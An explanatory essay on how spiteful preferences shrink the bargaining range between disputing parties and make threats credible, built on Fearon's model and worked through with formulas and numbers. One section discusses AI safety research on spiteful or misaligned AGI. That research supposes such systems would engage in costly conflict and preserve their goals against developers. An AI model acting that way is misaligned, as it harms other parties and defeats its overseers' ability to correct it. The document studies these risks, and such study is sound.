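# How Spiteful Preferences Narrow Bargaining Ranges and Make Threats Credible

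## Why two parties usually have something to settle on, and what spite changes

An agent has spiteful preferences when it counts another agent's loss as a gain of its own. Economists call such preferences negatively interdependent, because one party's good fortune lowers the other's utility (the number economists use to rank outcomes by how much an agent wants them). Most bargaining theory assumes instead that each party wants as much as possible for itself and is indifferent to how its opponent fares, and it explains why two such parties should usually be able to settle a dispute without a fight. Spite weakens parts of that explanation. It may shrink the set of settlements that both sides would accept, and it may make threats believable that would otherwise be bluffs.

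### The bargaining range

The standard account comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when wars destroy things both sides would rather keep. He modeled two states, A and B, disputing something represented as a line from 0 to 1, such as the share of a territory that A controls. A wants a point near 1 and B a point near 0. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting also reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, in the same units as the prize.

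A's expected result from fighting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c_A, or p − c_A, so A prefers any settlement that gives it more than that. B expects 1 − p − c_B from fighting. If a settlement gives A the share x, B keeps 1 − x, which is better for B than fighting as long as x is below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the total value the fight would destroy. If A is stronger, p is higher and the range moves toward larger shares for A, but its width stays the same as long as both ends lie between 0 and 1.

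If an even fight (p = 0.5) costs each side 0.2, each expects 0.30 from fighting, and any share for A between 0.30 and 0.70 leaves both better off. Fearon used the same numbers in dollars. Two people can split $100 or pay $20 each for an even chance at the whole sum, and in whole dollars every split from 31/69 to 69/31 is better for both than the gamble. The model doesn't determine which share in the range the parties settle on. If A knows B's costs and can present B with a fait accompli, A will take 0.70 and B will accept it.

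Fearon measured the costs of fighting relative to what the parties stand to gain, so the same battle damage means a larger c_A when A cares less about the prize. He also noted that the analysis parallels work on lawsuits, where the parties could save the expense of a trial by settling beforehand.

The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon thought particularly strong. The first is that both sides know there is one true probability of A's winning, even if their estimates of it differ. If each felt certain of victory, each would hold out for 0.80 and no division could satisfy both, but rational parties should realise that they can't both be right. The second is that neither side likes to gamble over the prize. The third is that the prize can be divided finely enough for some feasible split to fall inside the range.

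The assumption about gambling can be relaxed somewhat without eliminating the range. The lecture notes *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* replace a share x with x raised to a power ρ, where ρ above 1 describes a party that likes risk. In their example, the range still exists at ρ = 1.5 but is gone at ρ = 2. In the even fight above, the range narrows to roughly 0.45–0.55 if both sides have ρ = 1.5, and it closes at about ρ = 1.74.

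### Why fights happen anyway

If a bargaining range nearly always exists, we can't explain a war by saying that each side expected to gain from it. We have to explain what kept the parties from finding a settlement within the range, or from sticking to one. Fearon rejected all but three answers.

One reason two sides can fail to settle is that each knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to misrepresent them. The side that seems readier to fight gets better terms, so neither can rely on what the other says. In 1904 Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians. They had no reason to believe announcements about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack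 might have ruined it.

Another is the commitment problem, in which both parties prefer a settlement to war but know that one of them will break it. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its declining rival may attack while it still can. An advantage to striking first also narrows the range. Suppose that in the even fight whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A will now attack unless it gets more than 0.40, and B will attack if A gets more than 0.60, so half the range is gone, and at 70 percent none of it is left.

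Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often close the bargaining range completely. He thought it more plausible that they narrow the range and so aggravate the other causes of war. In a small range, he argued, an issue that is hard to divide is more likely to have no workable split, and problems of private information may be harder to overcome. He did not prove this in the article, but much of the argument about spite depends on it, because moderate spite also narrows the range without closing it.

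The last explanation is a prize that cannot be split, such as a throne. Fearon found it the least convincing of the three, since parties can usually add side payments, take turns or draw lots. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), denied that it is a separate explanation. If the two sides in the even fight toss a fair coin for the whole prize, each expects 0.50, against 0.30 from fighting, so there is an agreement that both prefer. The problem is getting the loser to honor the result, since the loser holds nothing after the toss and could still fight for 0.30. Powell treated parties who like risk in the same way, which leaves two explanations, information and commitment. His argument assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, and spite puts that assumption in doubt.

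### Spite, and harm as a means

Fearon wrote that war is inefficient after the fact unless states "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake, as a consumption good". He mentioned this exception only briefly, then assumed that both states' costs of war are positive and did not model states that enjoy fighting.

Spite is similar to that exception but not identical. A state that enjoys fighting benefits from the activity whatever happens to the opponent, so its enjoyment only lowers c_A. A spiteful state values the opponent's loss and may detest fighting. A war that hurt only itself would not appeal to it, and a way to hurt the opponent without a war, with little harm to itself, would do just as well. Spite of this simple kind does not change how a party ranks the possible settlements. B gets whatever A does not, so wanting more for oneself and wanting B to have less produce the same ranking.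 The two motives have different effects when value is destroyed, and the even fight destroys 0.4 of value, half of it B's.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. More than one formula fits that description. The word "intrinsically" excludes harm done only as a means to an end. For example, a lender who sues a defaulter only so that other borrowers will pay is not spiteful, and would drop the case if nobody else could hear of it. A lender who would continue the case at a loss even then is probably spiteful.

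The phrase "under some conditions" means that the definition covers vengefulness towards wrongdoers and hostility towards a particular group, as well as a general wish to see others do badly. Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to do great harm to others is rare in humans, but that a taste for punishing perceived wrongdoers is everywhere. They quote a 2019 review of research on revenge, which reports that people in economic games retaliate even against partners they know they will not meet again, something deterrence alone would not explain.

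Spite can still be useful to the agent that has it, because others avoid crossing someone known to be vengeful. One reader, commenting on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, asked how a motive could be both an end in itself and a commitment device, and found the answer in one of the post's footnotes. Evolution, or the training of an AI system, may favour vengeful agents because opponents give way to them, even though the agents themselves want revenge for its own sake.

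### How the argument reached AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes of advanced AI, applied these ideas to AI. In the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with general abilities at roughly human level or above. They asked whether such systems would avoid costly conflict simply by being capable, or by doing what their overseers want. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton started from Fearon's explanations and added miscoordination, as when two parties commit in advance to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

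Clifton then considered the extreme case of pure spite, in which an agent behaves as though it were minimising another agent's utility. No outcome is then better than conflict for both sides, so they have nothing to negotiate. He thought this case quite unlikely, but he worried about milder spite because it shrinks the range of outcomes that both sides prefer to conflict, which makes problems with information, commitment or coordination more dangerous. This argument applies Fearon's point about first-strike advantages to preferences.

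The 2023 post dealt with spite by itself. It focused on preferences because they are likely to be "stickier" than the rest of an agent's behaviour, since an agent with goals will generally act to keep them. Developers who fail to make a system do what they intend may still have kept it from becoming spiteful, and that success could last. Macé and colleagues were not confident that developers can do this, and they allowed that a less spiteful AI might attract worse offers. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) also lists the absence of spite among the traits worth having even in a misaligned AI. Its reasoning is that a trait this simple might appear fairly often under some kinds of training, so developers could influence it even where they could not instil something as complex as human values.

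Other writers have applied Fearon's model to AI without examining preferences in this way. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* assumes that the two sides' goals conflict and attributes the danger of war to poor information about AI capabilities, rapid shifts of power, and the lack of shared conventions that could limit a war. His remedies include better measurement of those capabilities and a cap on their growth, neither of which changes how much one side wants the other to lose. The Center has since moved on, and its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two research agendas, one on how undesirable personas emerge in language models and one on bargaining methods meant to prevent catastrophic conflict.

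### Three claims to test

The case that spite makes conflict worse contains three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

When a conflict destroys resources on both sides, the opponent's losses partly make up for a spiteful agent's own. Suppose A would give up half a unit of its own to take one unit from B. In the even fight, B's loss of 0.2 is then worth 0.1 to A, so A's own loss of 0.2 feels like a loss of 0.1. Macé and colleagues add that victory is more rewarding to a spiteful agent because the loser ends up with less. This raises the stakes for A, and because Fearon measures losses from fighting relative to the stakes, the same damage counts for less. Both effects raise the smallest share that A will accept. The next step is to calculate how much they raise it and how much spite would leave no possible settlement.

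Spite makes a threatener more willing to carry out a threat. Suppose A threatens to harm B unless B hands something over, and B refuses. Carrying out the threat would now usually gain A nothing and leave it materially worse off, and B knew this when it refused. The threat is credible if A would still prefer to carry it out after B refuses, and spite can give A a reason to do so. But B has a reason to comply only if complying prevents the harm. If A is spiteful, it may be tempted to take what B hands over and harm B anyway, so spite also makes A's promise not to harm B harder to believe.

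Spiteful agents do more damage when they carry out their threats. An agent that punishes only to deter has no reason to do more damage than deterrence requires, whereas one that values the harm itself has a reason to continue until the sacrifice needed to do more damage outweighs the value it places on that damage. Macé and colleagues say, however, that spite does not by definition raise the expected damage from conflict. That depends on how often fights break out as well as how bad they are, and an opponent that knows it is facing a spiteful agent may give way sooner.

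## How to write spite into an agent's preferences

To test these claims, we need a formula for A's utility, but "A counts B's loss as a gain" can be formalized in several ways. A may resent everything B has, or only enjoy what B suffers in a fight. It may care about how B feels rather than what B holds, or about how the two of them compare. Its hostility may be permanent or begin only when B provokes it. These agents can behave differently in the same dispute, so choosing a formula for convenience decides some of the results in advance.

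### Spite about what the other side has

The simplest formula is

U_A = m_A − s_A m_B

Here m_A and m_B are material payoffs, meaning what each agent gets for itself, leaving aside any concern for the other. The spite weight s_A is the most material payoff A would give up to take one unit from B. A selfish agent has a weight of 0. At a weight of 1, A cares only about the gap between the two payoffs. As the weight grows without limit, A approaches the pure spite that Clifton thought unlikely.

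When s_A is 0.5, the even fight is worth 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15 to A, and an equal split is worth 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. A therefore loses 0.10 by fighting instead of splitting, the same loss already found for such an agent.

This formula implies a constant rate of exchange, so A would give up as much of its own payoff to take away B's last unit as to take away B's first. It also makes the source of B's payoff irrelevant. A resents what B keeps under a peaceful settlement as much as what B would keep after a war, and it would give up some of its own payoff to hurt B in matters unrelated to the dispute.

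### Spite about damage only

Some agents may not mind B prospering but still enjoy hurting B once a fight starts. Such an agent, A, values a settlement only at its own share, x. It values a fight at p − c_A + s_A c_B, because it adds the fraction s_A of B's costs to its own expected result. With the same numbers, the equal split is worth 0.50 to A and the fight is worth 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

The difference is again 0.10 because both formulas put A's loss from fighting at c_A − s_A c_B whenever the proposed settlement equals the expected result of the fight (x = p). For any other settlement, the formulas give different losses. Another tenth of the prize raises A's utility by 0.15 if A resents what B has, since A gains 0.10 and B loses 0.10, but by only 0.10 if A's spite is only about damage. Only the formula in which A resents what B has therefore produces the higher stakes that Macé and colleagues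 attribute to spiteful agents.

Spite about damage also needs a baseline for measuring B's loss. The formula above compares the fight with a settlement at p, so A enjoys the destruction of B's property but not B's defeat. An analyst who thinks A would also enjoy B's defeat, but not the same transfer made through negotiation, has to add a term and defend the distinction. If c_B is fixed, s_A c_B only reduces A's cost of fighting, so we can't tell a spiteful agent from one that has lower costs or enjoys fighting more. The two agents behave differently when A can choose how much harm to do.

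### Spite about how the other side feels

A may want B to be unhappy, whatever B owns. But B's happiness may itself depend on A's, so the two utilities have to be solved together:

U_A = m_A − aU_B

U_B = m_B − bU_A

Substituting the second line into the first gives U_A = m_A − am_B + abU_A, and collecting terms gives

U_A = (m_A − am_B) / (1 − ab)

If ab is below 1, the denominator is a positive constant. Dividing by it changes neither A's ranking of outcomes nor its ranking of gambles over them, so A behaves exactly like an agent that resents B's material payoff with weight s_A = a. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) solves the same pair of equations with the signs reversed, so that negative numbers stand for spite.

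B's feelings about A don't affect how A ranks outcomes. Suppose A loses one unit. B enjoys this and gains b, which lowers A's utility by a further ab, which pleases B again. A's total loss is 1 + ab + (ab)² + ..., or 1/(1 − ab). Every gain or loss to A is multiplied by this same factor, so the order of A's utilities stays the same.

This equivalence holds for two parties but can fail with three. Suppose A is spiteful about B's utility, B is spiteful toward C, and C cares only about itself. Then U_A = m_A − am_B + abm_C, so A wants C to prosper because C's gains lower B's utility. If A were spiteful only about B's material payoff, A would be indifferent to C.

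When ab reaches 1, the equations no longer have a unique solution. With a = b = 1, they require U_A + U_B to equal both m_A and m_B. No utilities satisfy this unless the two payoffs are equal, in which case infinitely many do.

Above 1 there is a unique solution again, but it makes no sense. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, illustrate this with an example from the economist Ted Bergstrom. Hatfield and McCoy each choose how much whiskey to drink, up to one measure, and each subtracts twice the other's utility from his own pleasure in drinking. Solving the equations, Hatfield's utility is two-thirds of McCoy's whiskey minus one-third of Hatfield's own. Both men therefore abstain and get 0, although each would get one-third if both drank. The solution is absurd because the echoes grow. One measure of whiskey should raise Hatfield's utility by 1, lower McCoy's by 2, raise Hatfield's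 by another 4, and so on without limit, yet the algebra gives a finite answer with the wrong sign.

Intense mutual spite can be logically consistent. If each man resents what the other drinks with a weight of 2, his utility is his own whiskey minus twice the other's. Each drinks his full measure and ends up with a utility of −1, and both would be happier if the whiskey ran out. Two enemies could believably feel this way, so an analyst who needs weights this large should apply them to material payoffs.

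Heifetz and colleagues call the condition ab < 1 "non-explosive". They also consider a stricter test, under which the two parties must converge on the right utilities if they start with slightly mistaken ideas of each other's happiness and keep correcting them. With two people, this requires the size of ab, ignoring its sign, to be below 1. Two spiteful agents pass both tests or fail both, because ab is positive. The tests can give different results when A is spiteful and B is fond of A. If a is 2 and b is −1, A's ranking is sensible, but each round of correction doubles the error.

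Ray and Vohra's main theorem applies to situations in which each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the other players' payoffs. It requires coherence, which means that every combination of actions produces one stable set of utilities. Under coherence and some technical conditions, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that if no player can gain by changing only its own action, no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. The theorem covers hatred as well as love, so it might seem to make spite harmless.

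The theorem doesn't apply to the fights at issue here, because it assumes that people affect each other only by being happy or unhappy. Under that assumption, Hatfield cannot pour away McCoy's whiskey. Heifetz and colleagues, who reach the same conclusion under somewhat different conditions, trace inefficiency to cases where one person's actions affect another directly or where both draw on a limited stock. A war over a prize has both features. Ray and Vohra also show that the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of two parties making each other worse off, fits their framework only if one gives up coherence or lets utilities jump abruptly. They regard coherence as reasonable where people actually respond to one another's welfare, but not as a general rule for games.

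### Relative standing and relative gains

Economists who study status usually compare incomes by their ratio. In *Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Ok and Koçkesen (2001) assumed that people want a better position than their peers, whatever they regard as a good position. From this and other common postulates about choice, they derived preferences that depend on both own income and relative income. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) used this form to study when such agents end up materially ahead of selfish ones. Their agent's utility rises with its own payoff and with that payoff divided by the group average. For two parties, A's relative standing is 2m_A / (m_A + m_B).

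With the ratio, how much A wants to harm B depends on how much A has. If both hold 0.5 and B loses 0.1, A's standing rises from 1 to 1.11. If A holds 0.1 and B holds 0.9, the same loss to B raises A's standing only from 0.20 to 0.22, and if A has nothing, ruining B does not help A. An agent that subtracts s_A m_B would welcome the same loss to B equally in all three cases. The ratio is therefore a poor way to model desperate or vengeful agents, who want to take the other side down with them.

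Using the ratio also changes the result for the even fight. If we judge the fight by its expected payoffs, the two sides do equally well in it, as they do in an equal split, so A's standing is 1 in both. A then prefers the split however much it cares about standing, whereas an agent that subtracts B's payoff with a weight above 1 would choose the fight.

Koçkesen and colleagues also make a technical assumption that fails here. They assume that no payoff is negative, but the loser of the even fight gets none of the prize and ends up with a payoff of −0.2. An analyst can fix this by adding each side's other wealth to its payoff, but A's taste for harm then depends on the amount added.

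International relations scholars had a similar dispute about differences in payoffs rather than ratios. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states often refuse to cooperate because a partner might gain more than they do. He proposed that a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) reports that Grieco called k a coefficient of sensitivity to gaps in payoffs and believed it was above zero even between allies.

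In the notation used here, Grieco's formula is

U_A = m_A − k(m_B − m_A) = (1 + k)m_A − km_B

Dividing Grieco's formula by 1 + k shows that it expresses spite about what B has, with a weight of k/(1 + k). A sensitivity of k = 1 gives a spite weight of 0.5, and the weight stays below 1 however large k is. Grieco's state would therefore never give up a whole unit to take one from its rival. An analyst who adopts his formula implicitly rules out spite with a weight of 1 or more.

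Lieshout objected that the formula is also weaker than Grieco's argument. If a state expects 25 from an agreement and its partner expects 60, Grieco's verbal rule implies that the state refuses, since its partner gains more. But with k = 0.7, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts because the result is above zero. Lieshout also complained that Grieco ignored the status quo. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally benefits more. To predict whether any spiteful agent will accept a deal, we likewise need to compare its utility from the deal with its utility without one.

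A more basic objection is that the states Grieco described are not spiteful in the sense that Macé and colleagues gave the word, because they care about relative gains as a means to security. Grieco argued that no authority stands above states to protect them, so a partner's gains today may become a threat tomorrow. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, accordingly derived the concern from the constraints that states face instead of writing it into their preferences. A reliable guarantee against attack would remove A's objection to B's gains if A objected only because B might use them in an attack, but not if A were spiteful.

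Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two parties but found that the effect weakens as the number of parties grows. The ratio form behaves similarly, since in a group of ten a loss to one rival lowers the average by only a tenth of that loss. Grieco answered Powell and Snidal in their exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He argued that Snidal had used assumptions that avoided the realist case and that Powell had left out other sources of sensitivity to gaps. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of parties did not depend on those assumptions.

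Part of this debate is irrelevant when the parties are dividing a fixed prize. As *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) notes, every gain is then relative, whatever the parties care about.

### Spite that depends on what the other side does

The formulas so far specify what A resents. An analyst can add conditional spite to any of them by also specifying when A resents it. In the simplest version, s_A is zero until B refuses a demand or commits some perceived wrong, and positive afterwards.

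Suppose A is selfish at first but has a spite weight of 1.5 after a refusal. Before the refusal, A values the equal split at 0.50 and the even fight at 0.30. Afterwards, the split is worth 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25 and the fight 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15, so A now prefers fighting to terms it would have accepted before. The analyst has to specify what triggers the change, how long it lasts, and whether A foresees it. If A does foresee it, A may avoid making a demand that B is likely to refuse.

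A's belief about B's character may also trigger spite. In Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), players care about their own money and put some weight on their opponent's. That weight depends partly on how kind or spiteful they think the opponent is. Levine's slides *Modeling Altruism in Experiments* (1997) give it as (a_i + λa_j)/(1 + λ), where a_i is the player's own coefficient, a_j is the opponent's, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the opponent's character matters. The coefficients lie between −1 and 1, with negative values for spite. Suppose A's coefficient is a mildly kind 0.2 and λ is 0.5. If A thinks B's coefficient is 0.5, A puts a weight of +0.30 on B's money. If A thinks it is −0.8, the weight is −0.13, which makes A slightly spiteful toward B.

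It can be hard to tell conditional spite from permanent spite. Levine's slides pool the last rounds of several ultimatum experiments, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other either accepts the rest or leaves both with nothing. Responders refused 9 of 26 demands for $7. Refusing meant giving up $3 to deprive the other player of $7, which requires a spite weight above 3/7, or 0.43. Responders also refused 12 of 67 demands for $6, which requires a weight above 0.67, and none of the 37 demands for an even split. We would see these figures if about a third of people always had weights above 0.43 and a little under a fifth had weights above 0.67, but also if the same people were indifferent to strangers until a stranger asked for too much. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to let responders harm someone who had made no demand.

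### The problem of units

A spite weight is a rate of exchange between A's payoff and B's, so its size depends on how we measure them. Suppose we switch to a unit for B that is k times smaller, which turns m_B into m_B′ = km_B (k here is just a number, not Grieco's coefficient):

U_A = m_A − s_A m_B = m_A − (s_A/k) m_B′

kU_B = km_B − ks_B m_A = m_B′ − (ks_B) m_A

Multiplying B's utility by a positive constant k changes none of B's choices, so the two agents are the same as before, but their weights are now s_A/k and ks_B. For example, if both weights are 0.5 when all payoffs are in dollars, switching only B's payoffs to cents lowers A's weight to 0.005 and raises B's to 50. The product of the weights is 0.25 in both cases.

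The claim "A is more spiteful than B" therefore has no meaning until both payoffs are measured in a common unit. In a laboratory, that unit can be money. In Fearon's model, the whole prize is worth 1 to each side, so a weight of 0.5 means that A would give up half of what the prize is worth to it to stop B from enjoying all of it. This convention is convenient, but it makes the weight depend on the dispute. If the next prize matters twice as much to B and no more to A, the weight doubles even though A's attitude hasn't changed.

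Grieco's gap and the group average of Koçkesen and colleagues also require a common unit, since one can't subtract or average payoffs measured on different scales. The condition ab < 1 does not, because it depends only on the product. Ray and Vohra's version of coherence does depend on the units. Heifetz and colleagues point out that it excludes a pair of weights such as 2 and 0.25, yet a change of units turns these into about 0.71 each, which it allows. The quantity s_A c_B doesn't depend on the units, since c_B grows by the same factor by which s_A shrinks. We can check any formula about spite by counting one side's payoffs in cents. If this changes whether the formula implies that two agents can settle, the formula is wrong.

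### Choosing a form for a given dispute

The best evidence for choosing between the two formulas is how A acts when B prospers and no fight is expected. A firm that spends money to spoil a rival's unrelated business resents what the rival has. If the firm is ruthless in court but indifferent to the rival's success elsewhere, spite about damage fits better. Neither formula suits an A that is only protecting its security or reputation, like a lender who sues one borrower to warn others, so the model should include those motives directly.

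Spite about B's feelings is worth the extra algebra when A wants to humiliate B with little material loss, or when third parties are involved and B has enemies of its own. The ratio suits rivals for rank who would stop caring about each other's ruin if they had nothing left themselves. Conditional spite suits cases where A's dealings were peaceful until a particular event, but the analyst then needs evidence about the event as well as the weight.

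When the evidence doesn't show which form of spite A has, spite about what B has is the sensible starting point. It needs no baseline and allows negative payoffs, and both Grieco's formula and moderate spite about B's feelings reduce to it. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with spite about damage alone. If the answer changes, the outcome depends on whether A resents B's share of a peaceful settlement, so the analyst should investigate that.

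## How to calculate the bargaining range when one or both sides are spiteful

We find the bargaining range by calculating the share at which each side is indifferent between settling and fighting. We model spite as a dislike of what the other side has, so A's utility is U_A = m_A − s_A m_B, and we assume both sides know the costs, the spite weights and A's chance of winning.

### The smallest share A will accept

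If A settles for a share x, B keeps 1 − x, and the settlement is worth

U_A(settle) = x − s_A(1 − x) = (1 + s_A)x − s_A

If they fight, A expects p − c_A and B expects 1 − p − c_B, so the fight is worth

U_A(fight) = (p − c_A) − s_A(1 − p − c_B) = (1 + s_A)p − s_A − (c_A − s_A c_B)

A prefers to settle when the settlement is worth more than the fight. The term −s_A appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing the rest by 1 + s_A gives

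x > p − (c_A − s_A c_B)/(1 + s_A)

The numerator is A's own cost of fighting, less the satisfaction A takes in B's cost. The denominator measures A's stakes, because moving one unit of the prize from B to A is worth 1 + s_A to A. In the even fight (p = 0.5, costs of 0.2 each), an A with s_A = 0.5 values victory at 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and defeat at −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. The gap is 1.5, compared with 1 for a selfish A.

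The formula separates the two effects that Macé and colleagues described. Subtracting A's satisfaction in B's cost from A's own cost raises A's limit from 0.30 to 0.40. Dividing the result by 1.5 raises the limit to 0.433. If A's spite is only about damage, its limit is p − c_A + s_A c_B, which stays at 0.40.

### B's limit and the width of the range

B values a settlement at (1 − x) − s_B x and the fight at (1 − p − c_B) − s_B(p − c_A). The same steps show that B prefers to settle when

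x < p + (c_B − s_B c_A)/(1 + s_B)

The width of the range is B's limit minus A's. Over the common denominator (1 + s_A)(1 + s_B), the numerator is

(c_A − s_A c_B)(1 + s_B) + (c_B − s_B c_A)(1 + s_A)

When we multiply this out, s_B c_A and s_A c_B each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, which leaves

Width = (c_A + c_B)(1 − s_A s_B) / ((1 + s_A)(1 + s_B))

The even fight gives these results:

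| s_A | s_B | Smallest share A accepts | Largest share B lets A have | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.70 | 0.267 | 0.567 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.133 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the range has shrunk to a single point, where each side is indifferent between settling and fighting. Moderate spite on both sides narrows the range more than strong spite on one. Two weights of 0.5 remove two-thirds of the original range, while a single weight of 1 removes half.

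We can check A's limit against a published formula. Bolle and Otto, in *Role-dependent Social Preferences*, consider two people dividing a sum of 1, each of whom has some fixed amount to fall back on if the talks fail. They call the least that a player with linear spite or altruism will accept its "psychological outside option". If we replace the fallback amounts with the expected results of fighting, their formula becomes

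A's limit = ((p − c_A) + s_A(p + c_B)) / (1 + s_A)

This rearranges the limit derived above. It is easier to remember because it is a weighted average of the two selfish limits, with a weight of 1 on A's and s_A on B's. In the even fight with s_A = 0.5, the limit is (0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70)/1.5, or 0.433.

The costs of fighting affect the width of the range only through their total. Suppose the fight costs A 0.1 and B 0.3. With s_A = 0.5 and a selfish B, the range runs from 0.533 to 0.80. This is as wide as the range in the second row of the table but more favorable to A.

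The calculation assumes that both limits fall between 0 and 1. If A wins nine times in ten and each side's cost is still 0.2, a selfish B would let A have up to 1.10, but the whole prize is only 1.00. The range for two selfish parties therefore runs from 0.70 to 1.00. If A has a spite weight of 0.5, the lower end rises to 0.833 and the range is only 0.167 wide. A strong and spiteful party may therefore be hard to satisfy because the prize is too small.

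### Enjoying the fight and still preferring to settle

If s_A is above c_A/c_B, the satisfaction A takes in B's costs exceeds A's own costs. A would then rather fight than settle for p, the share it could expect to win, but it may still prefer some other settlements to fighting.

If A's spite weight is 1.5 in the even fight, its limit is 0.54, so it refuses an equal split. But it would accept a settlement that gives it 0.60. Compared with fighting, A gains 0.30 and B gains 0.10. B's gain bothers A as much as losing 0.15 of its own would, so A is ahead by 0.15 on balance. B also accepts, because it keeps 0.40 instead of an expected 0.30. The settlement saves the 0.4 that the fight would destroy, and A will agree if it gets at least s_A/(1 + s_A) of that saving, which is a third at a weight of 0.5, half at 1 and 60 percent at 1.5.

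Rabin (1997), in *Bargaining Structure, Fairness, and Efficiency*, disputes the common argument that informed parties will always find a way to avoid a costly trial, because a litigant who likes the other side's legal costs may go to court even knowing that she will lose. Suppose her chance of winning is zero, a trial would cost each side a fifth of the claim, and her spite weight is 1.5. She would rather sue than drop the case for nothing, but the least she would accept to settle is 0.04 of the claim, and a selfish defendant would pay up to 0.20 to avoid the trial. The case therefore goes to court only if something prevents the defendant from settling, such as a policy against paying claimants who have no case.

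Because A's limit is an average of the two selfish limits, it approaches but never reaches 0.70 as s_A grows. A's spite alone therefore cannot close the range unless the prize is too small to provide the share A requires. If B is also spiteful, the range closes once the product of the two spite weights reaches 1.

The higher stakes that Macé and colleagues mention make A demand more when its spite weight is below c_A/c_B. Above that ratio, A enjoys the fight, and higher stakes make it accept a smaller share because each extra bit of the prize is worth more to it. With a weight of 1.5 and spite about damage only, A would require 0.60, compared with 0.54 when it also resents what B keeps.

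### Where the middle of the range goes

One side's spite moves only that side's limit. In the second and third rows of the table, B will still let A have up to 0.70, so the only settlements lost are those that were worst for A. The midpoint of the range rises from 0.50 to 0.567 and then to 0.60. When both sides are equally spiteful and face equal costs, the limits move inward by the same distance and the midpoint does not change.

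The parties need not settle in the middle of the range. Guha (2016), in *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, reaches similar results from a model that predicts one exact division. Two players take turns proposing a split, and delay makes the prize worth less to both. A malicious player also gets a fixed bonus in every round in which the other has received nothing. If each round of delay cuts the value by 10 percent, a selfish proposer facing a selfish responder gets 0.526 of the prize. By Guha's formulas, a malice bonus of 0.04 per round for the responder alone gives the responder a large advantage, reducing the proposer's share to 0.316. If both players have that bonus, the proposer gets 0.505, which is closer to an even split. Her proof that the players agree immediately covers only bonuses that add up to less than 0.10. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Bargaining Game with Altruistic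 and Spiteful Preferences*, also find that a player's share rises with its own spite and falls with its opponent's.

Experimental evidence for the midpoint is mixed. Bolle and Otto applied it to an experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich, in which one player could fall back on 25 to 45 percent of the money and the other on 5 to 25 percent. If both players were selfish, the midpoint would give the advantaged player 0.60 on average, but the actual average was about 0.57. Bolle and Otto assumed weights of 0.2 to 0.7 for the advantaged player and 0.7 to 1.2 for the other, ranges they had used to explain a different experiment, and reported a prediction of 0.53. Putting the same weights directly into the limits gives about 0.55, which is closer to the actual average. But the model overstates how much shares respond to fallbacks. Bolle and Otto's estimate implies that an extra 0.10 to fall back on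 should raise the advantaged player's share by about 0.054, nearly twice the increase of about 0.028 found in the experiment.

If the midpoint is in A's favour, A might get a better deal when the parties settle, but whether A ends up materially better off also depends on how often they fail to settle.

### The condition for any set of deals

Many disputes involve choices other than how to divide a line from 0 to 1. For example, the parties may be choosing among a few treaties, each with its own consequences for both. We can handle these cases by comparing each deal with fighting. Let g_A be A's material payoff from a deal minus its expected material payoff from fighting, and define g_B in the same way for B. A prefers the deal to fighting if g_A > s_A g_B, and B prefers it if g_B > s_B g_A.

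Suppose first that s_A s_B is below 1. If both conditions hold, g_A exceeds s_A g_B, which is at least s_A s_B g_A. That is possible only if g_A is positive, and the same argument applies to g_B. Any deal that both sides prefer must therefore leave both materially better off than the fight. We can then divide both conditions by g_A to get

s_B < g_B/g_A < 1/s_A

On a graph with A's gain on the horizontal axis, B's gain on the vertical axis and the fight at the origin, selfish parties accept any deal above and to the right of the origin. Spiteful parties accept only deals in the wedge between two rays from the origin, with slopes s_B and 1/s_A. The wedge narrows as the weights grow. If A is selfish, the upper ray is vertical, so there is no upper bound on B's gain relative to A's.

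Counting B's payoffs in cents instead of dollars doesn't change which deals satisfy the condition, because it multiplies g_B, s_B and 1/s_A all by 100.

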